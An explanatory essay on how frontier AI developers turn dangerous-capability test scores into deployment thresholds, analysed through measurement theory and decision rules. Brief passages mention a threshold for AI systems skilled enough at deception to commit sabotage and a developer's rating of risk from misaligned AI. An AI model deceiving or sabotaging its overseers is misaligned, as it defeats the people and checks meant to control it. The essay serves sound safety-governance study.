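# Can dangerous-capability scores support fixed thresholds for deployment decisions?

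## How a test score comes to trigger a safeguard

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or automating AI research. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers compare the results with thresholds in their published safety frameworks. If a model reaches a threshold, it needs stronger safeguards, and in some cases the developer delays its release until they are ready.

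Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since published their own. In 2024, under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the leading developers agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. In a 2025 count, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies (cited in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

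In August 2026 an OpenAI model called Astra was nearing the most serious cyberattack threshold in the company's framework. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A threshold that triggers safeguards too early adds overhead like this for little benefit, and may keep useful answers from biologists and security researchers. One that triggers them too late allows a model with a dangerous ability to be released without protection. Both errors become more likely if a score means less than the people who set the threshold assumed. A score of 80% on a test is higher than a score of 40%, but it is much harder to establish that it reflects twice the ability, or that it has any fixed relationship to the chance of an attack.

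### From task to decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 sets out the steps from test task to release decision. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. For one set of biology tests, Anthropic and three outside partners first built long tasks in which the model, working as an agent with tools, must plan every step of acquiring a dangerous virus. The model succeeds only if it completes every subtask accurately.

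Turning graded answers into a score requires choices. Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are versions of the model from different points in training. Some were "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. For each automated weapons test, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot. The virology figures also allow for repeated attempts. On one task, the best-of-five score was 0.845, and on the other, the rate of succeeding at least once in five tries was 0.912. A single attempt by the release version would presumably have scored lower.

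Anthropic then compares the score with a cut score, the number at which it treats the result differently. Its cut scores do not all take the same form, as four of the biology tests show.

| Test | Cut score | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 84.5% and 91.2% |
| Virology questions with images | The average score of human experts, 22.1% | 47.7% |
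| LAB-Bench, four sets of multiple-choice questions on laboratory biology | Human level or better on all four sets | Above human level on three; not on interpreting figures |
| Designing DNA orders that evade safety screening | For at least one pathogen, a workable design that evades several screening methods | Workable designs or evasion, never both together |

These scores are used to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, which is usually described in words. In November 2025 Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The weapons threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No test measures this ability directly. The virology tasks stand in for parts of it, and Anthropic acknowledges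 that it is unsure how help measured in an evaluation translates into real-world help.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticises. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision about which safeguards the model needs. They released Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic describes its cut scores as a "useful reference point" for this decision, but whether the scores should bind the decision-makers is disputed.

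In everyday use, "threshold" can mean the description of a dangerous capability, the test score used to indicate it, or the moment of decision. The difference matters because a model can reach the score without meeting the description, and a company can decide that a model meets the description even though its scores haven't changed.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model lacks a capability. They use a task that should be easier than the dangerous activity itself. Any model able to carry out the activity should manage the task, so failure is good evidence that the capability is absent. A model that succeeds may have the dangerous capability, or the task may have been much easier than the real activity. Anthropic therefore states in the card that crossing the cut score on a rule-out test "does not automatically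 imply a rule-in", only that the test is no longer useful for ruling the capability out.

Rule-in tests are meant to show that a model has the capability. They set a higher bar: the model must reliably perform tasks that would themselves be a cause for concern. Even with these tests, Anthropic does not rely on the score alone, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer consider the evidence as a whole.

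A model can therefore score too well for a rule-out without anyone having shown that it is dangerous. On autonomy, for example, Opus 4.5 roughly reached the cut scores that Anthropic had set in advance for a straightforward rule-out. The capability threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. Anthropic then turned to a survey of 18 employees who were among the model's heaviest users for coding. None of them believed that it could fully do such a job. The company also judged that the model would probably lose coherence over several weeks of work and would not investigate or collaborate as a junior researcher could. It therefore concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold.

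Anthropic also committed to writing a sabotage risk report, to the standard that AI R&D-4 would require, for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It would then remain in compliance without having to make difficult judgments about whether models near the threshold had crossed it.

Anthropic's position on biological weapons was similar, though the scores were lower. The next threshold up, CBRN-4, concerned help to state weapons programmes. Opus 4.5 scored below the cut-offs for ruling out this capability on a set of computational biology tasks and in a trial with human experts. In the trial it was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models, but its critical errors made the resulting plans unworkable. Anthropic ruled the capability out but conceded that the case was less clear than it would have liked, partly because it had only a limited understanding of state weapons programmes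 and of how particular abilities would change the risk they pose.

A developer can also conclude that it has met a threshold before any test result shows that it has. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold. METR (2026), which tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, also thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the card assessed only Mythos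 5.2, while the filing also took account of the progress Anthropic expected from later models.

### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, does not specify cut scores. Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy's recommendations to the industry now call for a strong argument that a system is safe, whereas earlier versions relied on AI Safety Levels.

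The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that novel weapons require, so that a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Footnotes specify that the harm in question is at least comparable to that of COVID-19, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

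Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and skill at deception to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely.

The threshold for automated research comes closest to a number, and a company can meet it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years of progress at the baseline rate happening in one year. In its example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the "effective" scale of AI training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. Progress at double the rate would therefore mean growth of about 81 times in a single year, not 18 times (twice 9).

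The faster rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, Anthropic judged that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI.

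The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well.

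In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to count as Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. By then OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework, as Constantin reported.

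Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) begins with early-warning evaluations, followed by a broader assessment that includes explicitly determining whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company added another type of threshold, tracked capability levels, in certain domains. A model reaches the cyber threshold, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce from the September 2025 version, if it gives enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale."

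Google DeepMind's threshold depends on consequences in the world, compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues observe that a model could therefore count as High for OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's level. They add that Anthropic dropped its cyber category in version 3.0 of its policy, although it still runs and publishes cyber evaluations.

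Company frameworks have in turn shaped the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. According to Anterola and colleagues, the two state laws require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. In both California and the EU, developers choose the tests and cut scores.

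### Four forms of threshold claim

When developers, regulators and researchers put thresholds into numbers, their claims take four forms, which differ in the arithmetic they perform on a score.

The simplest kind of claim is that a model scores at least c, which requires only comparing its result with a fixed mark. The 80% line on the virology tasks and the comparison with the experts' 22.1% both take this form.

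Claims such as "at least twice the control group" come from experiments with people. One group works on a task with the model's help, a control group works without it, and the researchers divide the first group's result by the control group's. The difference the model makes is called its uplift. The ratio is one possible way to quantify phrases such as "significantly help" in the weapons thresholds. The multiple could also be three or five instead of two.

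A threshold such as "progress at least twice as fast" compares two rates of change, and Anthropic's acceleration threshold has this form. To apply it, an evaluator needs a capability index that covers many models over several years, along with a baseline rate and a recent rate of improvement on that index. Anterola and colleagues propose a rate of progress as a common minimum standard for automated AI research, and argue that it would cover the language of all three companies.

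The claim "probability of harm below p" leaves the test behind and concerns events in the world. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues work with expected harm, which for each route to an attack is

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. To take invented figures, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% chance of success and a million dollars of damage each come to an expected 20 million dollars. If a model raised the chance of success to 3%, it would add 10 million. Test scores enter as evidence about P, and sometimes about N. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to expected harm in so many words. Anthropic made a looser claim of the same family in its August 2026 Risk Report, when it moved its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". In the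 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which repeats the change, Anthropic attached no number to either word and gave as its reason greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

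## What each kind of scale allows one to say

A score can support one of these four claims but not another. Psychologists and physicists argued about why long before anyone tested an AI model. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. It came to focus on the sone scale, which puts numbers on how loud a tone seems to a listener. After seven years its 19 members still disagreed. One thought a law relating the strength of a sensation to that of its stimulus was meaningless until somebody could explain what it meant to add sensations.

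*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposes that measurement is any assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different types of scale, and the type determines which arithmetic makes sense.

### Four types of scale

Stevens identified a scale's type by the ways someone could change all its numbers and still have it serve its purpose. Measurement theorists call these changes admissible transformations.

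On a nominal scale, numbers are only names, like the numbers on football shirts. Any reassignment works as long as no two players have the same number.

An ordinal scale records only order. The usual example is mineral hardness, where a mineral ranks above any other that it can scratch. Any increasing function preserves the ranking, so the numbers 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 4, 9 or 5, 6, 700.

An interval scale also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps. Its admissible transformations have the form ax + b, with a above 0, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, F = 1.8C + 32. If the temperature rises by 10 degrees Celsius on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, it rises by 18 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit, so Monday's rise is twice Tuesday's on both scales. But a day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, because those temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees in Fahrenheit.

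A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only admissible transformation is a change of unit, which turns each value x into ax. Length, weight and periods of time are on ratio scales. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit.

One consequence for threshold claims is easy to miss. "Twice as capable" divides one score by another, so it needs a ratio scale. "Improving twice as fast" divides one gain by another. If every score x becomes ax + b, the b drops out of each gain and the a cancels:

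[(ax₃ + b) − (ax₂ + b)] / [(ax₂ + b) − (ax₁ + b)] = (x₃ − x₂) / (x₂ − x₁).

Comparing rates of progress over equal periods of time requires only an interval scale, which is less than a claim about a multiple, such as "twice as capable", requires.

Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal. Strictly, psychologists should not have averaged scores on these scales, because an average depends on the sizes of the gaps between points on the scale. Stevens did not want to outlaw the practice, which had "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, but the averages would be wrong to the extent that the gaps were unequal.

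### The same ranking with different gaps

Suppose models A, B and C solve 20%, 50% and 70% of the tasks on a test, and these scores show only the order of the models' abilities. Any increasing function of the scores, such as x²/100, would then represent the abilities equally well.

| | A | B | C | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, x | 20 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
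| New score, x²/100 | 4 | 25 | 49 | 21 | 24 |

The ranking is the same, but the larger advance is now from B to C. Changing the scale can also reverse a comparison of averages. A and C average 45 on the original scale, below B's 50, but 26.5 on the new scale, above B's 25.

A test designer can in effect square the scores without meaning to. Suppose each task has two steps, equally hard and independent of each other, and the model must get both right. A model that gets a single step right 20% of the time will complete 4% of the tasks, and the other two models, at 50% and 70% per step, will complete 25% and 49%. Anthropic's all-or-nothing virology tasks have this general structure.

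Allowing repeated attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose a model gets five tries, as on one of those virology tasks. If the tries are independent and the chance of success on each is p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. Models A, B and C would score 67%, 97% and 99.8%. The gap between A and B would be about ten times the gap between B and C, compared with one and a half times in the original scores. All three ways of reporting the results are legitimate, but which model appears to be the bigger advance depends on the way the developer chooses.

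Multiplying ranks is no safer than subtracting them. Engineers often grade hazards for frequency and severity and then combine the grades. Suppose one hazard has grades 2 and 5, which multiply to 10, and another has grades 3 and 3, which multiply to 9. If the engineers relabel grade 3 as 3.5, the grades stay in the same order, but the second product rises to 12.25 and the second hazard now ranks as more urgent than the first.

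*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes how the coarse grades in a US military standard can put two hazards in the wrong order. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The standard would arguably place both in its highest frequency class. It would then rate the small spills a medium risk and the large one a high risk, because each small spill is negligible. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the large one.

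### From observations to numbers

Stevens's types describe what people may do with numbers they already have. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) starts earlier, with the observations that justify using numbers at all. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky developed this approach, the representational theory of measurement, at length in *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume appeared in 1971.

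The theory begins with a set of objects and a relation that someone can observe between them. For AI models, the relation might be "at least as capable as". A numerical representation is a function f that gives each model a number so that

a is at least as capable as b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b).

For a finite set of models, such a function exists if any two models are comparable and the relation is transitive, meaning that if a is at least as capable as b, and b as c, then a is at least as capable as c. A theorem proving that suitable numbers exist is called a representation theorem.

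A uniqueness theorem then establishes which other numbers would work equally well. If the observations only order the objects, any increasing function of f works as well as f, so the scale is ordinal. With weight, people can also put two objects in the same pan of a balance, so the numbers must satisfy f(a and b together) = f(a) + f(b). If two objects weigh 2 and 3 and the pair weighs 5, doubling all the numbers preserves the sum, since 4 + 6 = 10. Squaring them does not, since 4 + 9 is 13 rather than 25. Only multiplication by a positive constant preserves all such sums, so weight is on a ratio scale.

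Therefore, nobody can tell the type of a scale from the numbers alone. The figures 20, 50 and 70 could be weights in kilograms or places in a ranking, and a reader can find out which only by checking the observations they came from.

Suppes and Zinnes defined a numerical statement as meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the measurements in it. In their example, the maximum temperature is 100 °F one day and 110 °F the next. The ratio of the second day's maximum to the first's is 1.10 in Fahrenheit, but in Celsius the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3 and the ratio is 1.15. The statement "today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" is therefore meaningless unless it names a scale. If it names Fahrenheit, it is true, but only relative to an arbitrary choice of units.

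A claim about scores is "meaningless", in the technical sense used here, if its truth depends on which of several equally valid sets of numbers is used. If a score only ranks models, calling one model twice as capable as another is meaningless in this sense, because other numbers that fit the evidence equally well would make it three or ten times as capable. Someone who says this may well still mean something sensible, such as that the model can do twice as many jobs.

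### Counting tasks and measuring a capability

Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks. As a count, this number is exact. Stevens put counting on a ratio scale, and Suppes and Zinnes went further and called it absolute, because there is no unit or zero to choose. A model that solves 90 of the tasks has therefore solved twice as many.

But developers set thresholds because they care about the capability behind the answers, not the 100 tasks themselves, and the count depends on which tasks the test's designers included. If the designers removed 40 easy tasks that both models solve, the scores would change from 45 and 90 out of 100 to 5 and 50 out of 60, and the stronger model would have solved ten times as many. If they instead added 100 easy tasks that both models solve, the scores would be 145 and 190 out of 200, and the stronger model would have solved only 1.3 times as many. The models and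 their ranking are the same in each case, but the ratio ranges from 1.3 to 10.

"Solved 45 of 100 tasks" can be an exact count and yet, as a measure of capability, only rank models without measuring how far apart they are. Much confusion about thresholds comes from doing arithmetic that is valid for the count and stating the result as a fact about the capability.

Many instruments rely on a physical law to convert a reading into a quantity. A kitchen scale works because its spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, and the force is proportional to the mass of the food. Suppes and Zinnes observed that psychologists often used instruments without this kind of justification, such as mental tests and questionnaires. They took the instruments' popularity as a sign that the readings had some value. Dangerous-capability evaluations also lack this justification, since no established law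 connects the share of virology tasks a model solves to how much it would help someone make a weapon.

### Calibrated scores

Stevens's list leaves out calibration, which matters a great deal for risk. A calibrated score corresponds to how often a stated outcome occurs among cases with that score. For example, a forecaster's 30% forecasts of rain are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days that receive them. Squaring every forecast would keep the days in the same order but lose the calibration, because the forecaster would announce a 9% chance for days on which it rains about 30% of the time.

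A table that converted 9% back to 30% would fix this problem, and some useful scores are little more than labels with such a table. For example, a hospital might grade incoming patients from 1 to 5 and find that 1% of patients at grade 2 and 8% of those at grade 4 die within a month. The grades are only ordinal, and the letters A to E would work just as well. But they support statements about the probability of death because the hospital has counted the deaths at each grade.

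A ratio scale does not guarantee calibration. Training compute has a true zero, and one model can be trained with exactly twice as much as another, but the amount of compute alone does not give the probability that anyone will be harmed. To claim that the probability of harm is below p, a developer needs evidence about outcomes, however good its capability scale is.

### The dispute over football numbers

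Stevens's critics objected mainly to his rules about which statistics researchers may use with each type of scale. Gaito (1980), in *Measurement Scales and Statistics*, reported knowing of no mathematical statistician who accepted them. Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, made an early and influential attack on the rules. Lord (1952), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, defended test scores, and the averages and correlations that researchers calculate from them, against what he called a "libel".

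Lord (1953) then made the case with a parable in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A retired professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The first-year players complain that their numbers are too low and say somebody must have tampered with the machine. A statistician calculates that all the numbers originally in the machine had a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, while the 1,600 that the first-years bought have a mean of 50.3. The difference of 4 is ten times the standard error, 16/√1600 = 0.4. A theorem that holds for any distribution shows that chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred times.

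The professor protests that nobody can average shirt numbers because they are only names. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works whatever the numbers stand for, and invites him to try it. The professor draws more than a billion samples of 1,600, and only two have a mean as far from 54.3 as the mean of the first-years' sample. Stevens's rules forbid this calculation, yet it led to a sensible conclusion.

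Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, pointed out that this conclusion is about the machine. The numbers serve only as names for the players, but their mean indicates how far the machine is biased towards low numbers. They showed that this bias can be measured on an interval scale, so Stevens would have had no reason to forbid what the statistician did. They add that Lord himself, in a 1954 follow-up, recommended rank-based methods for anyone who wants an unambiguous conclusion about a property that is at best ordinal.

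An evaluator who tests whether two models' average scores differ by more than chance is doing what Lord's statistician did. The calculation is sound and supports a conclusion about how the models perform on tasks of that kind, but not about how far apart they are in capability.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argued more broadly that scale type is not a fixed attribute of data and depends on what someone wants to find out. In their example, guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. A guest checking for a prize used 126 as a name. The same guest then looked around and doubted that there were 126 people in the room, which treats the number as a count. Another guest, who held ticket 56, realised that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order.

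Velleman and Wilkinson also noted that percentages, which have limits at both ends, fit none of Stevens's types. Their main complaint, a practical one, was that real measurements often fall just short of an interval scale, and an analyst who treats them only as ranks throws away information. In their experience, the methods Stevens forbade had often produced useful science.

This is a good argument for letting researchers explore data freely, but a much weaker one for announcing that a model is three times as capable as its predecessor. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves advised analysts to check, after reaching a conclusion, whether the data could plausibly support the scale that conclusion requires. A threshold claim is a conclusion that needs this check, so the two camps are closer on the point that matters for deployment decisions than their polemics suggest.

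The representational theory also allows for scales that are only approximately interval, as Suppes and Zinnes described. Suppose that observers can say which of two gaps is larger, and that three objects have the numbers 1, 1.5 and 3. The only constraint is that the second gap must exceed the first, so if the first two numbers are fixed, the third could be anything above 2. With 20 or more objects, and no extremely large or small gaps, the comparisons leave much less freedom in choosing the numbers. An evaluator with some way to compare gaps in capability could in principle use this approach to defend calling a capability score "roughly interval".

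### Testing whether an ability is a quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued that psychologists have seldom tested whether the attributes they measure are quantities, with differences that add up as lengths do. That an attribute is a quantity is an empirical hypothesis, and it could be false. In Michell's account, psychologists adopted Stevens's broad definition of measurement, then built tests and reported scores as if the hypothesis were true.

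Improved methods sometimes show that a property is a quantity. The scratch test can only rank minerals by hardness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention later methods, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, that allow scientists to represent hardness on a ratio scale. Mental abilities pose a difficulty because nobody can combine two of them the way a grocer puts two weights in one pan. In its final report, the British committee treated this as a fatal objection.

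Luce and Tukey proved in 1964 that quantities can be measured even when observers can only put outcomes in order. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, needs two factors that jointly produce an outcome. For AI, the factors could be the model and the type of task, and the outcome could be the share of tasks solved. If the model's ability and the ease of the task are both quantities and add together, the results must follow certain patterns.

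If a single number captures each model's ability, a model that beats another on one type of task must beat it on every type. Real results often break this rule. Claude Opus 4.5 scored above human experts on three sets of LAB-Bench questions but below them on interpreting figures. Assigning one ability number to the model and another to the experts cannot reproduce those results, however difficult each set is.

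A subtler pattern is called double cancellation. Suppose that models P, Q and R solve these percentages of hard, medium and easy tasks:

| Model | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| Q | 25 | 50 | 80 |
| R | 40 | 75 | 90 |

R beats Q and Q beats P on every type of task, so the ranking looks perfectly orderly. Now write p, q and r for the models' abilities and h, m and e for the ease of hard, medium and easy tasks. P does better on medium tasks (30) than Q does on hard ones (25), so p + m > q + h. Q does better on easy tasks (80) than R does on medium ones (75), so q + e > r + m. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling q and m, which appear on both sides, leaves

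p + e > r + h.

P should therefore do better on easy tasks than R does on hard ones. In the table, P scores 35 on the easy tasks and R scores 40 on the hard ones, so no additive scale can fit these results. If P had scored 45 on the easy tasks, the results would have met this condition.

When data do pass, differences in difficulty can be used to measure differences in ability. Suppose that Q does exactly as well on hard tasks as P does on medium ones, and that R does as well on hard tasks as Q does on medium ones. The gain in ability from P to Q offsets the same increase in difficulty as the gain from Q to R, so the two gains are equal. Given enough such comparisons, and some technical conditions that no finite set of data can check directly, both ability and difficulty are on interval scales.

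Psychologists have made little use of the method. The mathematics is demanding, and the original theory does not allow for random error, although a gap as small as that between 35 and 40 could easily be due to chance. Researchers have since developed statistical versions, but most testing organisations rely instead on item response theory, which estimates ability from patterns of right and wrong answers. Its simplest model also has an additive form, but theorists dispute whether fitting that model shows that the ability is a quantity. Vessonen argues in *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* that the two approaches can support each other.

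### Declaring the scale of an AI score

In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) proposes that AI researchers state such assumptions openly. Whenever they claim to have measured something, they would declare the objects or events the claim covers, the number system, the rule that links the two, and the transformations that leave the information intact.

Anthropic's score of 0.845 on one of the virology tasks illustrates what the last declaration would add. If Anthropic claims only that the best of five attempts earned this score on this task, the number should not be transformed. But to make a claim about the model's ability to help someone acquire a dangerous virus, Anthropic would have to say whether any increasing function of the score would represent that ability equally well. If any would, Anthropic could not say that the model had closed most of the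 distance to full capability.

Perrier also sorts some AI measurements into Stevens's types. Names of model architectures are nominal, leaderboards are ordinal, and training time, energy use and parameter count are on ratio scales. For interval scales, Perrier gives a hypothetical example, a capability score from an item response model. The paper outlines a research programme and does not establish that any existing capability score is on an interval scale.

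Even an ordinal scale may not be possible, since Perrier warns that AI systems may have no single order. Suppose that model A is best at planning, then B, then C. At laboratory troubleshooting the order is B, C, A, and at designing DNA it is C, A, B. Then A beats B in two of the three areas, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. An overall score would still rank the three models, but the ranking would depend on how many questions the designers included from each area.

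The table below gives the weakest scale that makes each kind of statement meaningful. A meaningful statement may still be false.

| Statement | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "The model solved 45 of these 100 tasks." | A count; no assumption about capability |
| "C solved twice as many of these tasks as B." | Two counts on the same tasks |
| "C is more capable than B." | An ordinal scale of capability |
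| "C is at or above the level marked by this cut score." | An ordinal scale, with the cut score relabelled whenever the scores are |
| "The gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B." | A scale that at least puts gaps in order; an interval scale is enough |
| "On average, A and C are more capable than B." | An interval scale |
| "Capability rose twice as fast this year as last year." | An interval scale that stays the same over both years |
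| "C is twice as capable as B." | A ratio scale |
| "Of attempts with the help of a model at this score, 3% succeed." | A calibrated score, of any scale type |

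## Pass marks: what a ranking alone can support

A pass mark requires less information from a score than any other kind of threshold. An evaluator just has to know whether a model's result is at or above some point c, and a scale that only ranks models is enough to show that.

### Relabelling the scores and the mark

Let g be any increasing function, x a model's score, and c the pass mark. If x ≥ c, then g(x) ≥ g(c), and if x < c, then g(x) < g(c). Applying g to every score and to the pass mark therefore doesn't change which models pass, even if it changes the gaps between scores.

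Anthropic relabelled scores in this way on one of its AI research tests for Claude Opus 4.5. The model had to forecast a time series, and its raw result was the mean squared error (MSE), where lower is better. Anthropic converted this to a score with the formula exp(−MSE/30), where higher is better. On the easy version, the model's lowest error was 5.66 and the human baseline was 5.8, which become scores of 0.828 and 0.824. On the hard version, the model's error was 5.71 against a baseline of 5.3, or 0.827 against 0.838. The model passes the easy version and fails the hard one on either measure. Dividing by 3 instead of 30 would have lowered the scores to around 0.15 without changing either verdict.

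A pass mark can also be a place in a ranking. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an RNA sequence design task that 57 people had also attempted, and set marks at their 75th percentile and their best score. These marks depend only on the order of the scores, so rescaling the scores without changing their order would leave the same people at each mark. However, Anthropic compared the marks with the model's mean score over eight attempts, which also depends on the gaps between scores. It could have avoided this by counting how many of the eight attempts beat the 75th percentile.

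### From rising danger to a single cutoff

A meaningful rule can still be a bad one, such as a rule that adds safeguards only to models that score between 30 and 40 or above 75. The case for a single cutoff assumes that models with higher scores are more likely to be dangerous. It also assumes that the more likely a model is to be dangerous, the more a developer stands to lose by leaving safeguards out rather than adding them.

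Together they imply that the net benefit of safeguards rises with the score, so it can change from negative to positive at most once. The best policy is therefore to set a single cutoff and apply safeguards only above it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that models scoring 20, 40, 60 and 80 have a 1%, 2%, 6% and 15% chance of causing a disaster that costs 100 million dollars, and that safeguards costing 5 million would prevent it. The expected losses without safeguards are 1, 2, 6 and 15 million, so safeguards are worthwhile for the models scoring 60 and 80. If the disaster would cost 300 million, the expected losses are 3, 6, 18 and 45 million, and safeguards are worthwhile for the model scoring 40 too. The cutoff is now lower, but there is still only one. Renaming the four scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 would not change these results. The ranking is therefore enough to justify using a single cutoff,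 but deciding where to put it requires probabilities and costs, which a ranking does not contain.

Whether the chance of danger really does rise with the score depends on how dangerous and safe models perform on the test. By Bayes's rule,

odds of danger given the score = odds beforehand × (chance that a dangerous model gets this score / chance that a safe model does).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it rises with the score, a property called a monotone likelihood ratio, the chance of danger also rises with the score, whatever the odds were beforehand.

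Suppose a test has ten tasks. A dangerous model solves each with an 80% chance and a safe one with a 40% chance, independently. Each solved task multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each failed task multiplies them by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, so solving a task instead of failing it makes the odds six times as high. If one model in ten is dangerous to begin with, a model that solves six tasks has an 8% chance of being dangerous, compared with 35% for one that solves seven and 76% for one that solves eight.

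Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin extended this reasoning in 1956 to abilities that vary by degree. Suppose a developer wants to detect models above a certain level of ability, and the likelihood ratio between any higher ability and any lower one rises with the score. The developer first sets the highest acceptable false-alarm rate among models at or below that level. Karlin and Rubin's theorem shows that, at every ability above the level, no other rule that stays within this rate detects more models than a score cutoff does. If scores are whole numbers, hitting the rate exactly may mean deciding at random for models right at the cutoff. The theorem gives a best cutoff for each false-alarm rate, but the developer still has to choose the rate.

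### The long virology tasks

Anthropic uses two cutoffs for the two long virology tasks that Opus 4.5 took. A score below 50% rules the capability out, a score above 80% rules it in, and a score in between leads to further evaluation. The argument for a single cutoff also applies to two. If each step to a stricter response becomes more worthwhile as the danger rises, the best response never becomes less strict as the score rises, so the scores divide into consecutive ranges, each with its own response.

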